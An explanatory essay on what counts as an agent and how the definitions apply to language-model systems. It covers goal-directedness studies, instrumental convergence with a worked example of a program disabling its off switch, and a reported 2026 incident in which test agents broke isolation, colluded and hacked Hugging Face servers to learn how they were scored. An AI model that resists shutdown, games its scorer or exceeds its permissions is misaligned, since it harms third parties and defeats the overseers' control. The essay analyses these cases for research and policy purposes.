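| Be able to question a final goal and give it up for a reason | Animals, very young children and perhaps some adults |
| Guide its own movements | A spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings |

Requiring agents to have chosen at least one final goal would exclude some people who plainly act. A man might take over his parents' farm, marry the girl next door and never seriously consider any other life. Schmidtz accepts that particular ends simply grip some people. The farmer still decides all day what to plant, what to sell and when to call the vet, and it would be strange if he became an agent only when he chose a final goal, such as fishing for its own sake.

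The farmer would count as an agent if he only had to be able to question his goals. He might give up farming if he came to think it was cruel to the animals. He may never have chosen the concern for animals behind that judgment, but this can't disqualify him, because everyone's choices start from concerns they didn't choose. A definition can't require much more choice than the ability to question one's goals without excluding ordinary adults.

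Requiring agents to be able to question their goals still excludes some people. A two-year-old who pushes a chair across the kitchen and climbs up to get the biscuits can't yet ask herself whether biscuits are worth wanting, but she is certainly acting.

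## Which AI systems count as agents under each definition?

Most definitions count a toddler as an agent, but they differ on software. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window, fix a program someone has chosen, or run for weeks with a memory and an instruction to look for useful work. It may count as an agent in one role but not another.

| System | Goal-based prediction | Counterfactual adaptation | Self-maintenance | Generating goals |
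| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Barely | No, unless one includes its designers | No | No |
| Trained Go network | Yes | No, unless one includes its training process | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Probably, within a conversation | No | Subgoals at most |
| Language-model agent on an assigned task | Yes | Probably | No | Subgoals |
| Long-running language-model agent with a memory and an open-ended instruction | Yes, though its next goal is hard to guess | Probably, and it can remember what it learned | No | New goals, from motivations that other people supplied |

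A thermostat barely passes the prediction test, because a simple rule predicts its behavior about as well as assuming it has a goal, whereas AlphaGo's policy network passes easily. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) suggests a related test, which counts a policy as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions. A sparse function gives a reward in only a few situations, such as when a player wins at Go. This restriction seems useful because it excludes functions that reward a policy for whatever it does.

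Nothing in the table passes the self-maintenance test. A language model is a file of numbers that stays on a disk whether or not anyone runs it. A long-running agent would come closer if it earned money and paid for its own computing, because its work would then keep it running. But someone could still pause it for a year and start it again, like the robot vacuum cleaner in the cupboard.

### Where does a language model end?

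The last three rows of the table could all contain the same model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* contrasts a model on its own, which turns one text into another and keeps nothing afterwards, with the same model in a loop that stores what has happened and passes it back to the model. On this account, the loop, which is not part of the model, determines whether the system counts as an agent.

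A chatbot passes the prediction test wherever one draws the boundary. If somebody asks it for a limerick about a cat, anyone can predict that it will write one by assuming that its goal is to do what the user asked. That goal leads to different behaviour with every message, but it is still a much better guide to what the chatbot will do than the model's numbers.

The system's boundary matters more for adaptation. A chatbot that reads that two commands have swapped effects can swap its commands too, but it won't know about the change in a new conversation. The system has adapted if the conversation counts as part of it, but not if only the model's weights count, because they stayed the same.

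A long-running agent can write "the commands are swapped" in a file and read it the next day. If the file counts as part of the agent, the agent has learned something; otherwise, it has only read something in its surroundings. The same question applies to people who rely on a note on the fridge, but they would also remember a good deal without the note.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* also distinguishes carrying out a policy from generating one. Cluster-management software carries out a policy when it applies fixes that its developers wrote beforehand, as does a spacecraft when it follows a mission plan with branches for emergencies. A language-model agent instead works out a course of action that didn't exist before it received its goal. The paper concedes that the model itself is a fixed function while it runs, so the agent generates a policy only if "policy"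 means the plan it makes.

### How hard do language models try?

To predict a system from its goal, it helps to know how fully the system pursues that goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures this with the score

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]),

where E[R] is the model's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R_c] is the best average result that a model with its capabilities could get.

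One task is to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model could average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can, but it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing it on parts of the job separately, such as finding the height of a single block. Each measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height, so a careful model will measure several times. They recorded the errors in the model's final estimates and simulated the towers it would build if it were equally accurate on the full task. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions: a fifth of its actions went wrong, and a fifth of the updates it received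 included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

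Prompting accounts for some of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the trait comes from how developers trained them. That training may have favored finishing quickly and keeping answers short, in which case a low score could mean that a model was weighing the tower task against a second goal. The newest of these models is more than a year and a half old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

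*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how well GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigates to a goal square on grids that it can see in full. The model chose an optimal move about 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

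In one version, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because the researchers changed what an action achieves and the model usually changed its behavior. It is the best evidence in these experiments for the "probably" in the table, though it involves only one model in a very simple world.

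The model didn't adapt perfectly. Without the door, three quarters of its bad moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. The researchers suspect this comes from training, since keys usually help in games. If so, the model was still following an association from training that didn't serve the goal in its prompt.

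They also looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They trained a small neural network to guess what was on each square from the model's internal activity, and it was right about 70% of the time. The resulting map put the model and the goal in roughly the right places but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on this reconstructed map. Many of its mistakes therefore look like the result of a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But some of these matches would happen by chance, because there are only four moves. The researchers also couldn't reliably redirect the model by altering its internal activity, so they don't know whether it uses the map to choose its moves.

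### Preferences that nobody assigned

In both of these experiments, a person supplied the goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had specified. They showed 23 models many pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model preferred.

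They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for inconsistent answers. The model's probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better than y by 1 on average and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

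Larger models fitted this pattern better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

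GPT-4o's answers implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to assign low utility to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, much as the stamp maximiser preferred to keep collecting stamps. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models resist such changes. They conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

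Probably no developer chose the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it came from pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, because larger models have similar preferences and developers train them on overlapping text. This might explain where the preferences come from, but it doesn't show that the model pursues them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences act as incentives. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A fitted utility function predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit it. They then asked each model for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome,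 which the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

If the models cared about these outcomes in the way a person cares about a cause, one might expect better work for the outcomes they ranked high. The judges found almost no difference:

| Comparison | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
| --- | --- |
| An outcome that the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
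| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on), against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result isn't distinguishable from chance, either overall or for any single combination of model and task. A direct appeal improved the models' work in 25 of 28 combinations, so they weren't already doing their best, unlike a professional translator who works equally well whichever charity will benefit.

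The fitted preferences predict which of two letters a model will pick, but not how well it will write. Dennett would consider a desire very thin if it helped to predict only answers to questionnaires. The comparison with harmful causes shows that a consequence can affect a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so training probably explains that effect. The effects of "try hard" and "world-class" plainly come from the prompt.

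Other evidence is mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models seem more concerned about other people and the environment when they answer direct questions than when they play strategic games. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that models' apparent cultural values may be an artefact of survey design. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive it. Zhou and Ackerman measured quality rather than persistence and didn't test the most advanced models of 2026, so preferences may influence some kinds of work and not others.

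*Social Priors* (2026) tests preferences more directly by offering a model two tasks, such as a piece of creative writing and something tedious, and making it complete the one it picks. The paper describes aversion to tedium as the largest known preference in this field. This aversion would at least be a preference about what the model itself does.

### What they do when nobody gives them a task

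In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory, a way to send messages to a human operator, and no task. Whenever a model finished a response, a program started it again with the model's notes from the previous cycle. Szeider ran each model three times for ten cycles each.

| What the model did | Runs | Which models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carried out a project | 7 | GPT-5 and o3 every time, Grok 4 once |
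| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 twice, Gemini 2.5 Pro once, Grok 4 once |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, Claude Sonnet 4 once, Grok 4 once |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 took up a search method in which simulated ants leave a scent on good routes. It had the idea of adding a repellent scent for bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step and found four bugs.

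Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by reading its own notes. It then changed the experiment to predict only the type of its first action.

All six models had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why GPT-5 always carried out projects and Opus always philosophised. Differences in training are the most likely cause. Szeider also thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from training on human writing, and doesn't regard it as evidence of self-awareness.

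The instructions may well explain what the runs had in common. They described each model as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. In the run with the ants, o3 began by adopting the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", a phrase from the prompt. The operator also had some influence, telling Gemini when it asked about its purpose that it had to come up with its own goals. A better experiment would give the same models several prompts, including one that doesn't mention exploring, and leave out the operator.

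The program around the model also matters because a language model normally stops once it has replied. None of these projects would have lasted beyond one response if the program hadn't kept restarting the model. No model requested more capabilities or took steps to keep running after its session, which is consistent with the conclusion that these systems don't maintain themselves.

Even so, o3 generated a goal in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. Nobody had asked it to work on simulated ants. It did so out of a motivation to explore, which Szeider's prompt supplied, and its preference for projects over philosophy presumably came from training. Neither fact disqualifies it under Luck and d'Inverno's definition or Castelfranchi's. The same is true of the coding assistants on the simulated island.

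### Are language models agents yet?

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents, but thought that a language model combined with tools and a memory of its own experiences might come closer to being one. Long-running language-model agents now have both.

An agent that keeps notes has a history of its own, which affects what it does next. It can also extend its abilities by writing a program and using it later. If subgoals count as new goals, such an agent seems to meet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conditions about as well as the octopus that looks for fish to hunt with. A chatbot that starts every conversation from nothing still fails to meet them, because nothing that has happened to that copy affects its next conversation.

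If only new final goals count, the 2024 verdict still stands, because none of these experiments shows an agent acquiring one. The model that picked up useless keys is a little like the monkey that keeps opening empty pods, but its attraction to keys probably came from training, whereas the monkey acquired its habit from its own experience.

Developers still say that people set the main goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". On the four-step ladder of goal-setting, this system chooses means and subgoals. The same month, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's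 AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A system can make many decisions while leading a project without deciding whether the project is worth doing.

Both companies are describing their own products and have reasons to sound advanced and in control, but outside observers say something similar. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton write that the goals of current AI systems are "mostly specified exogenously", meaning from outside, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. They don't think this disqualifies the systems as agents, though they point out that people and other animals also change their final goals.

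### Stricter criteria

As the word "agent" has spread, some researchers have called for stricter requirements on what counts as one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* gives the example of two papers at the same AI conference, one that used "agents" to mean language models that worked together on medical decisions and another that used it to mean programs that learned to play hide and seek. As early as 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

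The paper proposes three minimum requirements:

- The system's actions must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It must pursue goals, wherever they come from, by planning and carrying out several steps, and its goals must adapt to the environment.
- It must keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

A thermostat fails the criteria because it doesn't plan, and the Go network fails because it treats each position separately. The paper also excludes basic chatbots, on the grounds that they only turn inputs into outputs. This exclusion seems harder to justify, because a chatbot that persuades someone to sell their house has had a lasting effect on the world. A language-model agent passes if it keeps a record of its work, so the boundary falls between the third and fourth rows of the table.

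These criteria would also exclude a bacterium, because it doesn't plan. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the paper is about labels for software. It uses "agenticness" for what it measures and deliberately leaves "agency" to philosophers.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) sets a different minimum, requiring an agent to have some degree of perception, intent, judgment about what matters in its situation, limits on what it may do, and feedback. The proposal is theoretical, and its author, who works at an AI company, reports no experiments.

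Dias Ferreira then classifies agents by whether they have a mandate, meaning an authorisation to act on a person's behalf that the person can withdraw. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous in his sense because it acts on nobody's behalf, even if its goal came from outside. A coding agent working for a developer is delegated. So is a personal assistant with a standing mandate, although he puts it in its own category because it stays in constant touch with its user. This almost reverses Castelfranchi's usage, in which a person who takes orders can have goal autonomy but a program with built-in goals can't.

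Dias Ferreira also points out that most current systems start work only when a request, a schedule or an event triggers them. They can decide how to do a task but not whether anything needs doing. An assistant that notices a warning from work, a string of family messages and a health alert has to decide which of them, if any, is worth interrupting the user for. The ability to make that decision falls somewhere between choosing a subgoal and generating a goal, and long-running agents need it more than coding assistants do.

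### Profiles instead of a yes or no

Other writers assess agency along several dimensions instead of looking for a single threshold. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), describes a system by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), the complexity of a system's goals, and the generality of its abilities.

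Chai and Railton list seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

1. Representation: detecting features of the environment, its own state, and the actions open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: estimating how valuable each available action would be.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on that basis or another.
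5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these, because it only starts a fixed response to a stimulus. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is a limited kind of agent if it can map a room and start cleaning when it finds dust. They say the same about a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand in the same current might follow a similar path, but it isn't using anything it has detected to get somewhere.

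A profile can show differences that a yes-or-no answer misses. The Go network and a language-model agent both pass the prediction test. But the trained network scores zero for learning, while the language-model agent can learn within a task but may be worse at choosing its next move. A program like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, scores much higher for learning during training, but only within the game its designers chose.

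Profiles are less helpful for the dispute about where goals come from. Chai and Railton's second capacity covers both having goals and acquiring them, so a system that received its goal from a user could score as well as one that generated its own. The two systems might score differently on autonomy, depending on whether an instruction counts as outside control.

Anyone who uses a profile to make a decision also has to choose a cut-off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that divides one dimension, purpose, into levels intended as thresholds for managing risk. A system is at level 0 if it only reacts, level 1 if it can restate its goal but is easy to divert, and level 2 if it can keep a goal within a single context or for a short time. A thermostat would be at level 0, and a language-model agent could move from level 1 to level 2 without ever choosing a goal.

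## What depends on which definition is used?

Where to put the cut-off for agency depends on what someone has to decide. An engineer may need to know whether to leave a program running overnight with internet access, a court may need to know who should pay for the damage it did, and its owner may need to know whether deleting it would be wrong. These decisions seem to require different things from a definition. Chai and Railton don't look for a single correct definition of agency, and they remark that people have introduced definitions for different purposes.

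### Why almost any large goal could be dangerous

A well-known argument in AI safety starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities, help with a very wide range of final goals. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A system has a final goal.
2. It would be more likely to achieve that goal if it had more resources and nobody switched it off.
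3. It can work this out, and it chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best.
4. Nothing else that it cares about outweighs the gain.
5. So it will seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, even if people object.

Suppose a program is compiling a catalogue of every known beetle and has a 90% chance of finishing if nobody interrupts it. There is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first, so its overall chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the off switch would remove that risk but take time, leaving a chance of 0.88. If a finished catalogue is worth V to the program and an unfinished one is worth nothing, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.72V and disabling it is worth 0.88V.

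Disabling the switch is better for any positive V. The calculation would be the same for a collection of stamps, and it doesn't depend on whether a museum typed in the goal, training produced it, or the program came up with it on its own.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. If disobeying counts as a loss of c by the program's own standards, the program will disable the switch only if 0.88V − c is more than 0.72V, so V must be more than 6.25c. A designer can therefore avoid the conclusion by giving a system a strong enough aversion to disobeying or a weak enough interest in beetles.

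Goal autonomy could still make a system riskier, because a system that forms new final goals may adopt one that its developers never tested. But the argument doesn't depend on goal autonomy, because a system that never questioned its instructions could satisfy every premise.

### Six traits of a goal-directed agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the usual accounts of goals are too loose for this argument, because almost any behaviour fits some utility function. He adds that Dennett's intentional stance requires knowing roughly which goals a system is likely to have, and that nobody knows this about a very large new neural network.

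Ngo also separates what designers or evolution selected a system to do from what the system itself wants. Ants help to run complicated societies without understanding them. Similarly, a program could trade shares so well that it gained great power over the economy without understanding that it was doing so. It would be dangerous even though it didn't want power. When Ngo writes about an agent having a goal "of its own", he means that the agent itself is aiming at it, whether or not the agent chose it.

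He suggests six traits that make a system goal-directed, all of which come in degrees:

| Trait | What it involves | Something that would lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model |
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering program that can only split questions into smaller ones |
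| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by how good their outcomes are | A person who keeps a promise whatever happens |
| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A system that cares only about the next few minutes |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A committee whose members undermine each other |
| Flexibility | Changing its plans when circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

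Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers round traffic jams. Flexibility resembles the counterfactual adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require, but a system could have every trait on the list without choosing its goals or keeping itself alive.

Ngo argues that the inference from useful subgoals to dangerous behaviour holds only for agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from a lot of power, and who would pursue such subgoals to extremes. Somebody who wants a coffee could order ten to be slightly surer of getting one, but people don't think about coffee that way. An AI system might likewise not take its tasks to extremes. It might also have goals that rule out certain actions, or the goal of remaining under human control.

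An example from Bostrom seems to show the opposite. An AI system has the modest goal of finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, is true, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so. Ngo replies that the example leaves out how anyone gives a system a goal. If a system can only think about maths problems during training, and earns a reward for each solution, it might learn to want solutions by any means, or to want to solve problems by thinking. Only the first goal would give it a reason to take over the solar system.

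One could object that the two systems have the same goal, and that the more dangerous one is just more of an agent, since it considers larger and stranger plans. Which description is right hardly matters for safety. Ngo's reply does show a use for knowing where a goal came from, because a system's training is evidence, though weak, of what its goal is. Ngo expects that goals learned on small tasks could carry over to much larger ones, as human goals did. People evolved in small groups, and some now try to influence the whole world. He also expects companies to want agentic systems because they are more useful.

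### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been assigned ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Some exercises are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in.

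Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and list each one's apparent reasons:

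| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the exercises | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details that the agents could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that they had to break into | 25 |
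| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. They also warn that the model they used for analysis often made mistakes and was one of the models involved in the incident. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report, though they say they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

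The agents' most common reason for targeting Hugging Face fits a chain of subgoals. An agent's goal was to pass its exercise, which led to the subgoals of satisfying the scorer and learning how it worked, and the agent looked for that information at Hugging Face. A person had set the first goal, and the agents came up with the rest. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A system can therefore do serious damage without choosing its final goal, if it chooses subgoals nobody approved and is able to pursue them.

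The attack was also useless by the agents' own standards. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but thought the scorer would check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. A forecast that took account of this false belief might have come closer than one based on what would actually help the agents, which would have been wrong.

The incident only partly supports the instrumental-goals argument. The agents looked for access and information that might be useful for many purposes. But some volunteered for experiments because the results might help others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own exercise or end their run for good. We wouldn't expect this from a system with a strong drive to survive. It is still consistent with the argument, which predicts that an agent will avoid being switched off only when staying on serves its goal, but only if these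 agents had some goal besides passing their own exercise.

One agent that gave up a large remaining budget wrote that its own prospects were perhaps already close to zero. This would explain why it had little to lose, but not why it wanted to help. It may have adopted the group's success as another goal. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one cause of the incident, and reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises altogether. It suspects that the unauthorised collaboration began with training in which agents were meant to work together. If so, the motive for adopting the new goal came from training, just as a taxi driver's motive for adopting her passenger's goal might come from her upbringing.

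Passing an exercise is a much smaller goal than taking over the economy, which makes Ngo's hope about small-scale goals look less secure. He added that an agent would have to pursue its subgoals to extremes, and these agents did pursue theirs far. They had a lot of time, many of their exercises had no legitimate solution, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI's remedies include rewarding its models for stopping when a task is broken and training them to stay within their original permissions. Both would change how the models pursue a goal, regardless of who sets it.

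METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by what it did to avoid detection. These criteria apply even to an agent with an assigned goal, and they don't require an opinion on whether the agent really has desires. For safety, a definition should therefore be broad and focus on how persistently and flexibly a system pursues its goals and how much it can affect. If a definition required goal autonomy, someone could conclude that the systems in July weren't agents and take fewer precautions.

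### Moral agents without minds

A further question is whether anyone could blame those agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. For example, if a woman sees somebody drowning and refuses to help, other people may blame her.

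Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose that something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They give three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

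An observer applies these criteria at a "level of abstraction", a choice of which features of the system to look at. The observer then sets a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that learns from experience how much of a drug to give each patient, and the highest safe dose is 10 mg. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, the program is good as long as it never gives more than 10 mg, and evil if it gives 11 mg even once. The hospital can then call it the source of the harm and stop using it without claiming that it meant to hurt anyone. Floridi and Sanders want to separate these two judgments, and they think their approach also covers animals and organisations.

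Floridi and Sanders accept one drawback of their view, that it greatly enlarges the class of moral agents. Their approach identifies what did the harm, but the word "evil" seems too strong for a program with an arithmetic fault. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both their notion of morality and their three criteria.

People who consider the same program at different levels can also reach different conclusions about it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of a program from its designer's. A user who sees the drug program's behavior change over several weeks might conclude that it is adaptable, while its designer might see that it is following a lookup table that never changes. The paper argues that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

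That verdict seems right for the drug program. It is harder to apply to a language-model agent that keeps notes, because its notes can change even though its weights are fixed. If a large enough table could also represent a person's behaviour, then following a table can't by itself excuse anyone. A better reason to hold the designer responsible is that the designer knew, or could have found out, what was in the table.

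### Does blame require goals of one's own?

Brey (2014) describes what he calls the standard conception of a moral agent, which includes only adults capable of moral reasoning, because only they are expected to behave morally and answer for it if they don't. Young children and animals don't qualify, so the toddler who climbs to get the biscuits is an agent, but it would be unfair to blame her as one would blame an adult. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* also ties moral agency to being accountable for one's behaviour, and asks whether the conditions for this presuppose consciousness.

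Some philosophers think machines can't be responsible because somebody designed them. On this view, designing a machine is like covertly manipulating a person. If a hypnotist made a man want to rob a bank, one would blame the hypnotist. A company can be responsible even though people set it up, because its members can choose to do something else, but a machine has no such members.

Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why evolution and upbringing don't excuse people in the same way. Evolution, unlike a designer, has no intentions. But parents do, and a man whose parents raised him to be ruthless is still to blame for cheating his customers. The difference may be that he can notice what his parents did to him and reject it. If so, responsibility depends on the ability to question one's goals, and a designed machine with this ability might be responsible too. One defender of the manipulation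 argument accepts that a weak enough kind of design could leave room for responsibility.

The agents in July showed some of what moral reasoning requires, because moral considerations sometimes changed what they did. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their assignment, and a few refused to take part because it was unethical. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

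Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as permission. A person who did this would be gullible or dishonest, but it isn't clear whether the agent was either. When a model writes that something is wrong, this shows that it can apply a moral word, but not that it could give up a goal because of what the word means.

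Blaming the agents would also leave most of the practical questions unanswered. Hugging Face couldn't collect damages from them. People at OpenAI had decided to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and in late May an internal team had seen signs of similar behaviour. One can ask whether those people took enough care, whatever one thinks about the agents.

### What the law asks

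The law mostly does not depend on whether a machine is an agent. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition has applied since February 2025.

The objectives can come from anywhere, whether a developer wrote them down or they are implicit in how the system behaves. In the Act, "autonomy" means only some independence from human involvement, which is close to executive autonomy. A philosopher who took it to mean giving oneself the law would misread the Act. An ordinary thermostat doesn't count, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. AlphaGo's policy network could count, because it produces its moves from what it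 learned in training.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law defines artificial intelligence in nearly the same words as the EU does, including "explicit or implicit objectives".

Under AB 316, the person suing still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Suppose an AI agent cancels the wrong family's lease and leaves them without a home. The company that built the agent can argue that the family's landlord was at fault, but it can't argue that the agent acted on its own.

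Assigning liability without first defining agency is sensible, because the concept is unsettled. A dog acts when it bites the postman, and on Steward's view it settles what happens, but courts can make its owner pay without deciding whether Steward is right. If a machine ever became fully responsible for an accident, its developer could still be to blame, because more than one party can be at fault.

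### Agency as a ground of moral status

Moral status concerns how people should treat something, rather than what they can expect of it. Philosophers call something a moral patient if it matters morally for its own sake. A toddler is a moral patient, although nobody would hold her responsible for much.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, considers two features that might make an AI system a moral patient. One is consciousness. The other is what they call robust agency, and the argument from it has two main premises:

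1. Robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient.
2. Certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions are enough for robust agency, and some AI systems will have them in the near future.

Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that both premises are true, though they don't claim to know that either is. They conclude that AI companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies. Even a small chance of serious harm can be a good reason to check before acting.

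They distinguish three levels of agency:

- An intentional agent sets and pursues goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A reflective agent can also think about those states and endorse or reject them, as Frankfurt's willing addict does.
- A rational agent can also assess whether it has good reasons for them.

It isn't obvious which level of agency would be enough for moral status. The second level can't be required, because the toddler has moral status without having reached it. But the argument needs only the claim that some level is sufficient. A system could matter because it is a reflective agent, and the toddler because she can feel pain.

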